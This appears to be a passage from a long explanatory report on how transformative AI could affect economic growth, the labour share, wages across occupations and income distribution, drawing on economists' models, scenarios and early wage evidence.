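The survey closed in February 2026, and the 14 percent chance that the economists gave the rapid scenario is the figure most likely to be out of date, because it was a forecast of how fast AI would progress. Their growth forecast for that scenario assumes the progress, so news about AI's abilities does not affect it in the same way. It could still be wrong, because the respondents had no experience of such an economy. Most seem to have relied on the nearest precedent, the post-war boom of 1951 to 1973,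 when growth averaged about 4 percent. The economists' pooled answers implied a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent in that scenario by mid-century.

Other economists get much lower estimates by counting the tasks AI affects. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which ties the economy-wide gain to the affected tasks' share of GDP. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent in tasks worth 5 percent of GDP, output rises by about 0.75 percent. Acemoglu's own estimate is about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's literature review. The review also cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will add 1.5 percent to GDP by 2035, and an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year in the countries most exposed to AI.

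With 1.5 percent more GDP, the break-even labour share is 59.1 percent, so workers lose if their share falls by one point. If gains at the top of the OECD's range last ten years, the break-even share is about 53 percent. The task-counting method suits AI that makes existing work a little cheaper. It leaves out AI that invents new products or speeds up research, which are the main reasons people expect 10 percent growth.

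### The case for explosive growth

Growth is usually called "explosive" when it reaches about 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two or three years. After ten years at that rate, R would be about 11, and a transfer of only 5.3 percent of GDP would put workers back on the no-AI path even if they earned nothing.

The argument builds on Korinek's point that labour is the bottleneck. If machines could do all the work, including the work of making more machines, a country could double every input and so double its output, again and again. Growth would then follow a simple rule:

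> growth = (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its simulations with 20 percent of output invested, capital worth two and a half years of output, and depreciation of 5 percent a year. With those values, the rule gives an ordinary growth rate of 3 percent. Growth rises to 11 percent if machines become twice as productive, and to 27 percent if they become four times as productive. A country could reach 15 percent with today's machines by investing half its output, but its people would have to consume less. Trammell and Korinek, who review models of full automation, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, while wages could rise or fall.

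How much AI speeds up growth depends heavily on whether it can do research, since better machines come from research. New ideas are getting harder to find. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites an estimate that American researchers' productivity halves every 13 years. Automated research would have to more than offset that decline. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find two feedback loops that could do this. Advances in one field of research speed up the others, and higher output funds more research. In their simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and only 5 percent of other research is.

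Infinite growth is a sign that a model has left out something that would eventually stop it, but the model may still be right about the acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that these models are fragile, because growth eventually slows again if output rises even slightly less than in proportion to capital. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper is one of those the Foundation criticizes, argue that new ideas can make up the shortfall. On the estimate of research returns they use, growth still explodes when a 1 percent increase in capital directly raises output by only 0.68 percent. The Foundation doubts that the estimate would hold if researchers were as plentiful as computer chips, and nobody has data from such a world. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth only about even odds by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour broadly arrives.

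### The bottleneck argument

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) accepts that AI could speed up growth but argues that "weak links" will delay the large gains. For example, modern desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. Average US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period in which electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet came into use. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay suggests in a blog post (Conversable Economist, 2026) that all those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent.

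Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti turn the idea into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

> (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like the left and right shoes of a pair. As it approaches one, abundance in any single task is enough to make output boundless. Their preferred value is 0.3.

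Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2 percent, even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Cognitive work makes up about a third. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by about 19 percent if the elasticity is 0.3 and by 50 percent if it is 0.5. At 0.75, output would more than triple. Much of the disagreement over explosive growth is about this elasticity, and the evidence for its value comes from an economy in which people still do most of the cognitive work.

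In this calculation, workers start with two-thirds of GDP, and half of that is pay for cognitive work. If the displaced office workers found no other jobs, the labour share would fall from 67 to 50 percent. With R at 1.19, the transfer needed would then be about 6 percent of GDP. That is slightly more than in Tabarrok's techno-optimist case, even though the labour share falls far less here.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future year by year. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 percent above their old trend. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Their examples include helping a patient with dementia through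 a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, automating the other 95 percent would make output about 3.6 times as large, and growth would then settle at the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

These simulations rest on an estimate of how many tasks firms have automated since 1950. The two economists got this estimate, which they call "heroic", by asking ChatGPT. On their main figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

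In 2021 another economist, Benjamin Jones, gave an example of a bottleneck when he reviewed Tom Davidson's report on whether AI could bring growth of 30 percent a year. *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* points out that self-driving cars replace the driver but don't get the passenger across town any faster, and that adding more of them makes traffic worse. Davidson replied that enormous growth would not require new kinds of transport. If everyone in the world consumed what people on $1 million a year consume today, average income would be 100 times higher, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth.

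Davidson's reply is a good answer to the claim that nothing would be left to produce. It is weaker as an account of what the poor would get, because millionaires spend part of their money on houses in good locations and on other people's time, and AI can't copy either for eight billion people.

Other replies accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they would last. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, while the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come sooner. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia argue that bottlenecks help bring about their own automation. In their model, as Windfall Trust summarises it, workers move into the tasks that machines can't yet do,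 and their work produces data that developers use to train the machines. Wages hold up for a while and then stagnate. The model assumes that ordinary work yields usable training data. It also assumes that enough data can eliminate errors altogether, which is doubtful.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links, which seems right. The economists' elasticities will soon stop mattering if AI is about to do nearly everything, but they matter more than any benchmark if AI still can't do a tenth of tasks. Growth of 10 percent a year within a decade is possible on this evidence, but only if robots and research both go well, so a government that counted on it would be taking a big risk.

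Slow growth need not produce the bad case, however, because growth and the labour share depend on each other. When people are the bottleneck, their work is scarce and employers have to pay for it. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, capital's share stays near today's level, so workers don't lose out in the first place. In their model, the labour share collapses only when machines take over the last weak links, and then growth explodes too.

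The labour share could still collapse while growth stays ordinary if AI is only slightly cheaper than people. If a firm replaces $100 of wages with $95 of computing, the workers lose $100 and the economy saves $5. The same could happen if something other than labour limits production, such as land, electricity or chips, because its owners would then collect the income that scarce workers would have had. A labour share of 22.9 percent with 2 percent growth would require one or both of these effects to be very large. A fall of five or ten points with growth of 2.5 or 3 percent is much easier to imagine, and would require transfers of between zero and about 7 percent of GDP.

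The Anthropic Institute's "extreme" scenario is close to the break-even line. In that scenario, set out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and GDP ends up 32.4 percent above the no-AI path, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026). By the formula, workers as a whole would need a transfer of 0.3 percent of GDP to break even.

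### Growth so far, and the signs of trouble

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised estimate reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). That is far above the 2.4 percent average over the five years to 2025, but one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting increase. The rate was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of that year, and the government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was almost a percentage point lower than the revised one.

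Total factor productivity is the part of growth that does not come from extra workers or capital. It is a better guide to whether AI is making the economy more productive, because building data centres does not raise it by itself. It grew by about 1 percent a year over the same five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The economists in the institute's survey expected it to grow by about 2 percent a year by 2030 in the rapid scenario. The computer boom of the late 1990s added roughly 0.65 points.

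The transfer formula also works as a yearly test. Workers as a group keep up with the no-AI path as long as output per person, multiplied by the labour share, grows by at least 2 percent a year. Starting from a labour share of 60 percent, that allows the following falls:

| Growth in output per person | Largest fall in the labour share in one year |
|---|---|
| 2% | none |
| 3% | 0.6 points |
| 4% | 1.2 points |
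| 5% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 4.4 points |

Even the small numbers are large by historical standards. ITIF calculates that the US labour share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over 73 years. But those small falls have added up, and the share was at a record low by September 2026, according to Roytburg's *'I don't think there's a floor'* (2026).

Growth would be too weak to offset the fall in the labour share if the share dropped by more than the table allows. Suppose output per person grows by 3 percent in a year while the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent. The share could have fallen only to 58.3 percent without reducing labour income per person, so workers as a group would need a transfer of 1.3 percent of GDP. The test should cover about three years, because recessions and data revisions can move both figures in a single year by as much as AI does. Published GDP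 growth rates also include population growth, which must be subtracted first.

Productivity data would give an earlier warning. If total factor productivity were still growing at around 1 percent a year in 2029 while the labour share fell by half a percentage point or more each year, AI would be replacing workers without making the economy much more productive, and the country would be heading towards the bad case. A separate check on the investment boom is whether consumption per person speeds up within a few years of the data centres opening. If GDP keeps growing quickly but consumption does not, the extra output is going into more equipment, and GDP growth overstates how much there is to redistribute.

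## Wages while AI does office work but not manual work

Some workers can lose heavily even if workers as a group lose nothing overall, and who loses depends on which jobs AI can do. Software can draft contracts, write code and answer customers' emails, but it cannot rewire a house. Until capable robots arrive, AI will compete mainly with people who do cognitive work (office, professional, managerial and sales jobs). On average, they earn more than other workers. If AI holds down their pay while plumbers and electricians stay scarce, the pay gap between the two groups will shrink.

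Manning (2024), in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, argued the opposite, that AI would probably widen the gap at first by making well-paid office workers more productive. He and three co-authors had estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that a system like GPT-4 could help people do twice as fast, and that share was highest in jobs paying around $90,000 a year. Both forecasts start from the fact that AI reaches well-paid office jobs first, but they differ over whether it makes the people in those jobs more valuable or replaces them.

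### A model with two groups of workers

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios come from a model of a period when AI does office work but not manual work. Korinek and colleagues divide American workers into a cognitive group, which makes up 62 percent of employment, and everyone else. The second group includes electricians and builders, but also cleaners, cooks, care assistants and drivers. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks and robots do not improve, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

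A task in the model is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract. AI either helps a worker do the task faster or does it alone. When AI does it alone, the wage for that task goes to the owners of capital instead. The firm's savings make the economy more productive, which can raise pay elsewhere.

How much it raises pay elsewhere depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. Cheap office work is then a poor replacement for manual work and mostly increases the need for it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI speeds up designs and permits, more projects can go ahead, and each of them needs builders. With an elasticity of 0.5, the model's equation for pay in the second group comes down to this:

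> pay = (output ÷ number of people doing the work)²

Output, the number of manual and service workers, and their pay are all multiples of their levels on the no-AI path. If output is 10 percent higher and the number of these workers is 5 percent higher, their pay is about 10 percent higher. If the number of workers is also 10 percent higher, their pay is the same as it would be without AI.

The model assumes that capital grows slowly, with the stock rising by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what its owners can charge for its use. While capital is scarce, its owners keep much of the gain from AI. Under this assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.7 percent above the no-AI path. It would be 30 percent above if investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return, a case where a theorem of Caselli and Manning implies that new technology cannot lower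 the average wage. It would be 9 percent below if the stock of capital rose by only 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in what owners can charge.

People also change occupation slowly. In US data from the 2010s, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. The figure was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. The substantial and extreme scenarios make switching harder still, because much of the group would be looking at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created. Pay also adjusts slowly: each year, cognitive pay moves halfway to the level at which everyone in the group could find work, and firms lay off the people they don't want to employ at the going rate.

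### The three scenarios for 2030

The table shows the economy at the start of 2030. Percentages with a plus or minus sign are relative to the no-AI path.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
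| Cognitive pay | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Pay rises more outside cognitive work in every scenario, though in the modest one the difference is too small to notice. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers as a group roughly break even, as the transfer formula showed, and nearly the whole gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers' combined pay is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI, while other workers' combined pay is higher by about the same dollar amount. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its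 no-AI level would take about 9 percent of GDP.

Tradespeople's 34 percent gain depends on office workers being unable to move into the trades. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, about 13 of every 100 workers have left cognitive jobs, of whom about 5 have found other work and 8 are unemployed. If people could change occupation instantly and at no cost, the model's equations imply that everyone would earn the same wage, 6 or 7 percent above the no-AI path. Most of the wage gain outside office work therefore comes from a shortage of workers, and it would fade as people retrained.

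The fall in cognitive pay depends just as much on how quickly wages adjust, and economists have no agreed estimate of that speed. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive pay could drop at once to the level that clears the market, it would end up 42 percent below the no-AI path, other pay would be 70 percent above it, and cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6 percent. If wages were very rigid, cognitive pay would end up 2.8 percent above the path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would have no job. Pay statistics cover only people in work, so they would make the rigid-wage case look much better for office workers despite its higher unemployment.

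Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median result from their answers was close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic, some economists who commented on a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

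The model also overstates the gains from changing jobs. In the model, a laid-off accountant who finds work as an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which in the extreme scenario is 51 percent more than former colleagues still in accounting earn. In the studies that Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who found new jobs took pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and the losses were concentrated among those who changed occupation.

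### The scenarios applied to actual pay

In the model, everyone earns the same wage before AI arrives, so AI creates a pay gap. Inequality narrows only when the same wage changes are applied to an economy where office workers start out earning more.

The next table does this for five American occupations, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for median pay in May 2024. It leaves out ordinary wage growth, which would raise every figure by the same percentage.

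| | Group | Median pay | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Cognitive | $133,100 | $132,700 | $117,800 |
| Accountant | Cognitive | $81,700 | $81,400 | $72,300 |
| Electrician | Other | $62,400 | $66,000 | $83,300 |
| Customer service representative | Cognitive | $42,800 | $42,700 | $37,900 |
| Home care aide | Other | $34,900 | $37,000 | $46,600 |

The accountant initially earns 31 percent more than the electrician. That lead shrinks to 23 percent in the substantial scenario, and in the extreme scenario the electrician earns 15 percent more than the accountant. The developer earns the most throughout.

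AI may not help all low-paid workers, because many cognitive jobs are modestly paid. In the extreme scenario, customer service representatives end up earning less than home care workers and less than half as much as electricians, who already earned more than they did. These figures apply one percentage change to a whole group of jobs, which is crude. Call-centre workers may well fare worse than the average cognitive worker because AI can do so much of their work.

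### Three ways for the gap to narrow

The pay gap can shrink whether tradespeople get richer, stay where they are or get poorer. Suppose an accountant would earn $80,000 without AI and an electrician $60,000, and AI raises output by 10 percent. The electrician's pay in the table comes from the formula above, and the accountant's pay is an assumption.

| | Extra people doing manual work | Electrician | Accountant | Gap |
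|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI path | – | $60,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Trade pay rises | 5% | $65,900 | $72,000 | $6,100 |
| Trade pay stands still | 10% | $60,000 | $72,000 | $12,000 |
| Trade pay falls more slowly | 15% | $54,900 | $61,000 | $6,100 |

The gap shrinks to $6,100 both when trade pay rises and when it falls. In the second case every worker is poorer, so a smaller gap doesn't show that workers have gained. Output is still 10 percent higher in that case, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain plus some of what workers used to earn. Inequality between workers and owners grows, while inequality among workers shrinks.

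Total labour income can fall while GDP rises if capital is scarce. Korinek and colleagues model a case that combines the AI abilities of their "substantial" scenario with heavy automation, slow job switching and a supply of capital that responds little to its price. In this case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. Keeping cognitive workers at their no-AI income would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

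AI could also affect wages by crowding people into physical jobs as it takes over tasks that rely on intelligence. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, note that AI can multiply at the speed of software, while factories, machines and workers cannot. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, describes two opposing effects on pay in physical jobs. More AI makes physical work more valuable; a surgeon, for example, is more useful when diagnoses are better. But every person who moves into these jobs adds to the supply of physical labour. According to Stull's (2025) summary of Kording and Marinescu's model, wages may rise at first and fall later as automation spreads. In the model, more AI eventually adds little to output, because the physical side of the economy can't keep up.

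Crowding depends on how easily people can change occupation, and the best evidence suggests they would struggle. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, sorted 306 US occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they use, and estimated how workers responded to automation between 1980 and 2010. People moved readily between jobs that used similar skills. But technology tends to affect similar jobs at the same time, so a data analyst who loses work to AI will find financial analysis and market research under the same pressure. Changing occupation recovered only about 20 percent of the wages workers lost to automation.

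AI that does office work but not manual work is bad for office workers and good for electricians, whose training usually takes years and often ends in a licence. Workers in physical jobs that a newcomer can learn in a few weeks, such as cleaning, delivery and basic care work, have much less protection. On the figures that Korinek and colleagues use, the people most likely to move into manual work are sales and office workers rather than managers. If displaced office workers do crowd into manual work, they will probably go into low-paid jobs, so cleaners' pay could fall while electricians' pay rises sharply. A model that puts electricians and cleaners in one group cannot show their pay moving in opposite directions.

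### Narrowing by making hard jobs easier

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also find that AI narrows pay gaps, but for a different reason. In their model, AI can speed up a task, take it over, or simplify it by lowering the skill it requires. Simplification helps less skilled workers most, because they couldn't do the task well before. People without an accountant's skills move into office jobs, rather than accountants looking for manual work.

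They estimated the model on the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. In the model, each worker has five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and falling one level short of a task's requirement in any of them makes the worker about 4 percent less productive at that task. They then used language models to rate how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task.

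In the moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent and the 90–10 ratio falls by 24 percent, for example from 5 to 3.8. This ratio is the pay of a worker who earns more than 90 percent of workers divided by the pay of one who earns more than only 10 percent. It falls by 13 percent with slow AI progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. If AI did not simplify tasks, inequality would rise slightly, so the result depends on the ratings of how much easier AI makes each task.

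Low-paid workers currently use AI less, and firms have to spend time and money on it before they benefit. When Althoff and Reichardt account for both, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. Because the average barely rises while the gap narrows, some workers must be losing. The average gain could be larger if adopting AI came to take less time and money than it does now.

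Simplifying a job can also lower pay for people already in it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost routine tasks to computers. Inventory work became easier to get into but paid less. In Autor and Thompson's account, the effect on pay depends on whether the machine takes over the expert or the routine part of the job. If AI does a bookkeeper's typing, the remaining work is more skilled and pays more, but if AI does the judging and leaves the typing, more people can do the job and it pays less.

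Althoff and Reichardt leave out unemployment and income from capital, which account for most of the harm in the extreme scenario. Their results are therefore better evidence about employed people's pay than about household incomes.

### Gaps that widen at the same time

Pay at the very top may rise faster than other pay even as the wages of accountants and electricians converge. In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers' pay equals the price of AI that does the same work, so it falls as that price falls. The pay of people who build AI grows faster than GDP because other employers have to compete with AI companies for them. If building AI takes equal shares of both kinds of labour, the ratio of AI builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay quadruples each time AI's productivity doubles. For a third group, who are neither replaced by AI nor employed in building it, pay rises in line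 with GDP. Jackson and Kanik mention nurses and some service workers, and electricians would presumably belong in this group too.

In this model, retraining does not reduce the ratio of AI engineers' pay to replaceable workers' pay. If some replaceable workers become AI engineers, engineers' pay falls, but this makes AI cheaper and lowers replaceable workers' pay by the same proportion. The people who retrain are still better off. Replaceable workers' pay starts rising again, along with GDP, only once AI has completely displaced them from ordinary production and they work on building AI instead.

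AI could also widen the wealth gap. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), used British survey data on 28,588 employees. About 60 percent of workers near the 90th percentile of income were in jobs highly exposed to AI, against 15 percent near the 10th percentile. The high earners also owned the most wealth and kept more of it in shares and other assets with high returns.

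In their main simulation, AI lowers the Gini coefficient for wages by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale and raises the coefficient for wealth by 7.2 points. A well-paid lawyer, for example, could lose salary to AI but make up for it with dividends. They calculate that the earlier automation of routine work raised the wage coefficient by 2.1 points and the wealth coefficient by 6.9. When they allow for AI making some high earners more productive, the fall in wage inequality shrinks and may disappear, which makes Manning's forecast plausible again.

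### What has happened to pay so far

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that jobs exposed to AI are already paying less. It compares occupations within the same US industry before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using a rating of how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. It covers only knowledge industries such as finance, information and professional services. Before 2023, pay in more and less exposed occupations showed no systematic difference in trend. By 2025, median hourly pay in a highly exposed occupation (the 90th percentile of exposure) was 4.9 percent lower than if it had kept pace with pay in a barely exposed one (the 10th percentile). The study found no detectable difference in employment.

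The effects were larger for new jobs. By 2026, advertised pay had fallen by 8.7 percent on the same comparison, and starting pay by 10.8 percent. Pay fell by about 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, while Azar and colleagues found no clear effect on senior ones. So AI may be narrowing pay gaps between occupations while widening those between junior and senior workers. Workers in exposed jobs also became less likely to move straight to another employer, which suggests that they had fewer good offers and less bargaining power.

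These estimates compare exposed workers' pay with everyone else's, so they would be the same whether exposed workers' pay had fallen by 4.9 percent or everyone else's had risen by about 5 percent. We therefore can't tell from them which of the three kinds of narrowing is under way. The main alternative explanations are higher interest rates and the retreat from remote work, both of which affected office jobs in the same years. Azar and colleagues control for each occupation's suitability for remote work and for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, and still find the effect. The effect on median pay was larger in 2024, at 6.7 percent, than in 2025, so it has not grown steadily with AI's abilities.

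In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that using a chatbot at work had no significant effect on pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI could do long tasks alone. The study also compares people who use chatbots, or whose employers encourage it, with people in similar jobs who don't. If AI lowered the pay of all accountants equally, this method would miss it, but a comparison between occupations could detect it.

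Young workers have fared worst in the US employment data. In *No Widespread Displacement...* (August 2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. In a 2025 version of this research, they found that firms were adjusting mainly by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay. Azar and colleagues instead found lower pay and stable employment. Both could be right if employers hire fewer beginners and offer less to those they do hire, since beginners are too small a part of most occupations to noticeably change total employment. Either way, the losses so far have fallen on people at the start of office careers, many of whom earn less than an experienced electrician.

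Official figures for the first years after ChatGPT do not show a boom in trade pay. Between May 2022 and May 2024, median pay rose by 3.5 percent for electricians, 4.8 percent for plumbers and 4.7 percent for accountants, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Consumer prices rose by more than 7 percent, so real pay fell for all three groups, and the pay gap between accountants and electricians widened slightly. The bureau pools three years of survey responses, so its figures are slow to show changes, and the period ends before most of the data-centre boom, which needs many electricians. If that boom raises their pay, the increase will partly reflect construction that could stop.

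### Why tradespeople are not the poorest

Even a large rise in pay for the skilled trades would mostly help people in the middle of the income distribution. The median electrician earned $62,350 in May 2024, about a quarter more than the median American worker. The poorest tenth are largely people with little or no work.

The official US poverty count is a fair guide to who they are, because it covered 11.1 percent of the population in 2023. It goes by cash income rather than consumption, so the match with the poorest tenth is not exact. On the figures in the Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States: 2023*, every 100 people in poverty included roughly:

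- 30 children
- 16 people aged 65 or over
- 32 adults of working age who did no paid work that year
- 17 who worked part time or for part of the year
- 5 who worked full time all year

Their income also comes from different sources. In *The Distribution of Household Income, 2016*, the Congressional Budget Office (2019) calculated that the average household in the lowest fifth had $21,000 before federal taxes and means-tested benefits, which go only to people with low incomes, and $35,000 after them. Means-tested programmes therefore supplied at least two-fifths of the final amount, counting health cover at its cost to the government. The $21,000 included Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, so only part of it was pay. These figures are ten years old and cover a fifth of households, but work probably provides an even smaller share of income in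 the poorest tenth.

Suppose a poor household gets 40 percent of its income from a care assistant's wages and 60 percent from benefits. If pay outside cognitive work rises by 34 percent, as in the extreme scenario, and benefits don't change, the household's income rises by about 14 percent. A retired neighbour who lives entirely on benefits gains nothing, and may have to pay more for home care because care assistants earn more. If displaced office workers instead crowd into care work and push its pay down by 10 percent, the first household loses 4 percent of its income.

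The extreme scenario could also change who the poorest are. With 12 percent of the labour force out of work, many former office workers could fall into the bottom tenth once their savings and unemployment insurance ran out.

Falling real pay in jobs that need little training, such as cleaning, care and delivery, would be an early sign of trouble for the poorest if office employment were shrinking at the same time. Electricians' pay would be a poor early indicator, because the training their trade requires keeps newcomers out and would protect electricians the longest.

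## Wages and prices once machines can do physical work

A licence and years of training protect electricians from competition with displaced accountants, but not with a robot that can wire a house. Suppose such a robot costs $60,000, lasts five years and needs $8,000 a year for electricity, repairs and software. If it works 5,000 hours a year, each hour costs $4, compared with the roughly $30 an hour that an American electrician earns.

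Any fall in pay from $30 to $4 would be gradual, because while robots are few, their owners can charge nearly as much as an electrician does. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works through a similar case, in which firms build computing power for a newly automated task. At first the machine earns as much as the worker it could replace. As firms build more machines, both earn less. Once machines have taken over the task completely and the workers have moved to other tasks, pay starts to rise again. If there are no other tasks to move to, pay does not recover, and people can earn no more than it costs to hire a machine that does the same work.

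### Why better machines can raise average pay

The most optimistic result about wages comes from Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*. They start from the fact that workers receive whatever output is left after the owners of capital have been paid:

> total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which capital costs 40 and workers get 60. A new technology lifts output to 110 with the same people and machines. If the interest rate and the price of machines stay the same, capital still costs 40, so workers get 70. If firms then buy more machines that add 20 units of output, under competition those machines also cost 20, so workers still get 70. Output is now 130, and the labour share has fallen from 60 to 54 percent, but pay has risen by a sixth.

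Caselli and Manning derive three results from this reasoning. The average real wage rises as long as machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. Even if that condition fails, at least one kind of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, every kind of worker gains, because pay in different jobs then rises and falls together. In the abstract of the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) more cautiously call it "unlikely" that technology would lower everyone's wages.

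The interest rate is the weak point of this argument when the technology is transformative AI. If a higher rate raised the cost of capital from 40 to 52 in the example, workers would get only 58 of the 110 units. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the rate. But they compare economies that have stopped growing, and they note that the rate depends on growth in most models. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent after full automation.

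Caselli and Manning also give exceptions. Companies that gain market power can keep the benefit as profit, and the owners of another scarce input, such as a rare earth used in robots, could collect it instead of workers. If robots become identical to people, labour is no longer scarce and their method no longer works.

The proof also assumes that everyone buys goods in the same proportions, so it leaves out the possibility that rents rise and hurt poor tenants most.

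### Who gets the income

Workers' long-run share of national income depends on whether any essential work still needs people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) works out the shares for three cases. In its framework, physical capital, which includes computers and robots, does nothing without instructions from people or AI software.

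| | Physical capital's share | Human work's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a tool that people use | Settles below 100% | The rest | Rises at first, then falls to zero |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | Settles below 100% | The rest | Rises for longer, then falls to zero |
| AI does all essential tasks | Rises to 100% | Falls to zero | May surge, then falls to zero |

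A calculation with their equation shows why the last case is so different. Suppose people and AI each start with half of the income paid for instructions, and the amount of AI then grows while the number of people stays the same.

| Amount of AI | People's share if AI complements them (elasticity 0.5) | People's share if AI replaces them (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 91% | 24% |
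| 100 times as much | 99% | 9% |

As long as production still needs people, abundant AI makes their labor scarce by comparison, and most of the income goes to them. They lose that share once AI can replace them, because there is more AI labor than human labor. AI software loses its share too, because anyone with the hardware can run another copy, which leaves hardware as the scarce input.

The economy approaches these limits over an unspecified period. The framework assumes that machines perform all physical action, so it is little help in analysing a period when robots are scarce. Growiec and colleagues mention in a footnote that such a shortage could temporarily benefit manual workers at the expense of office workers.

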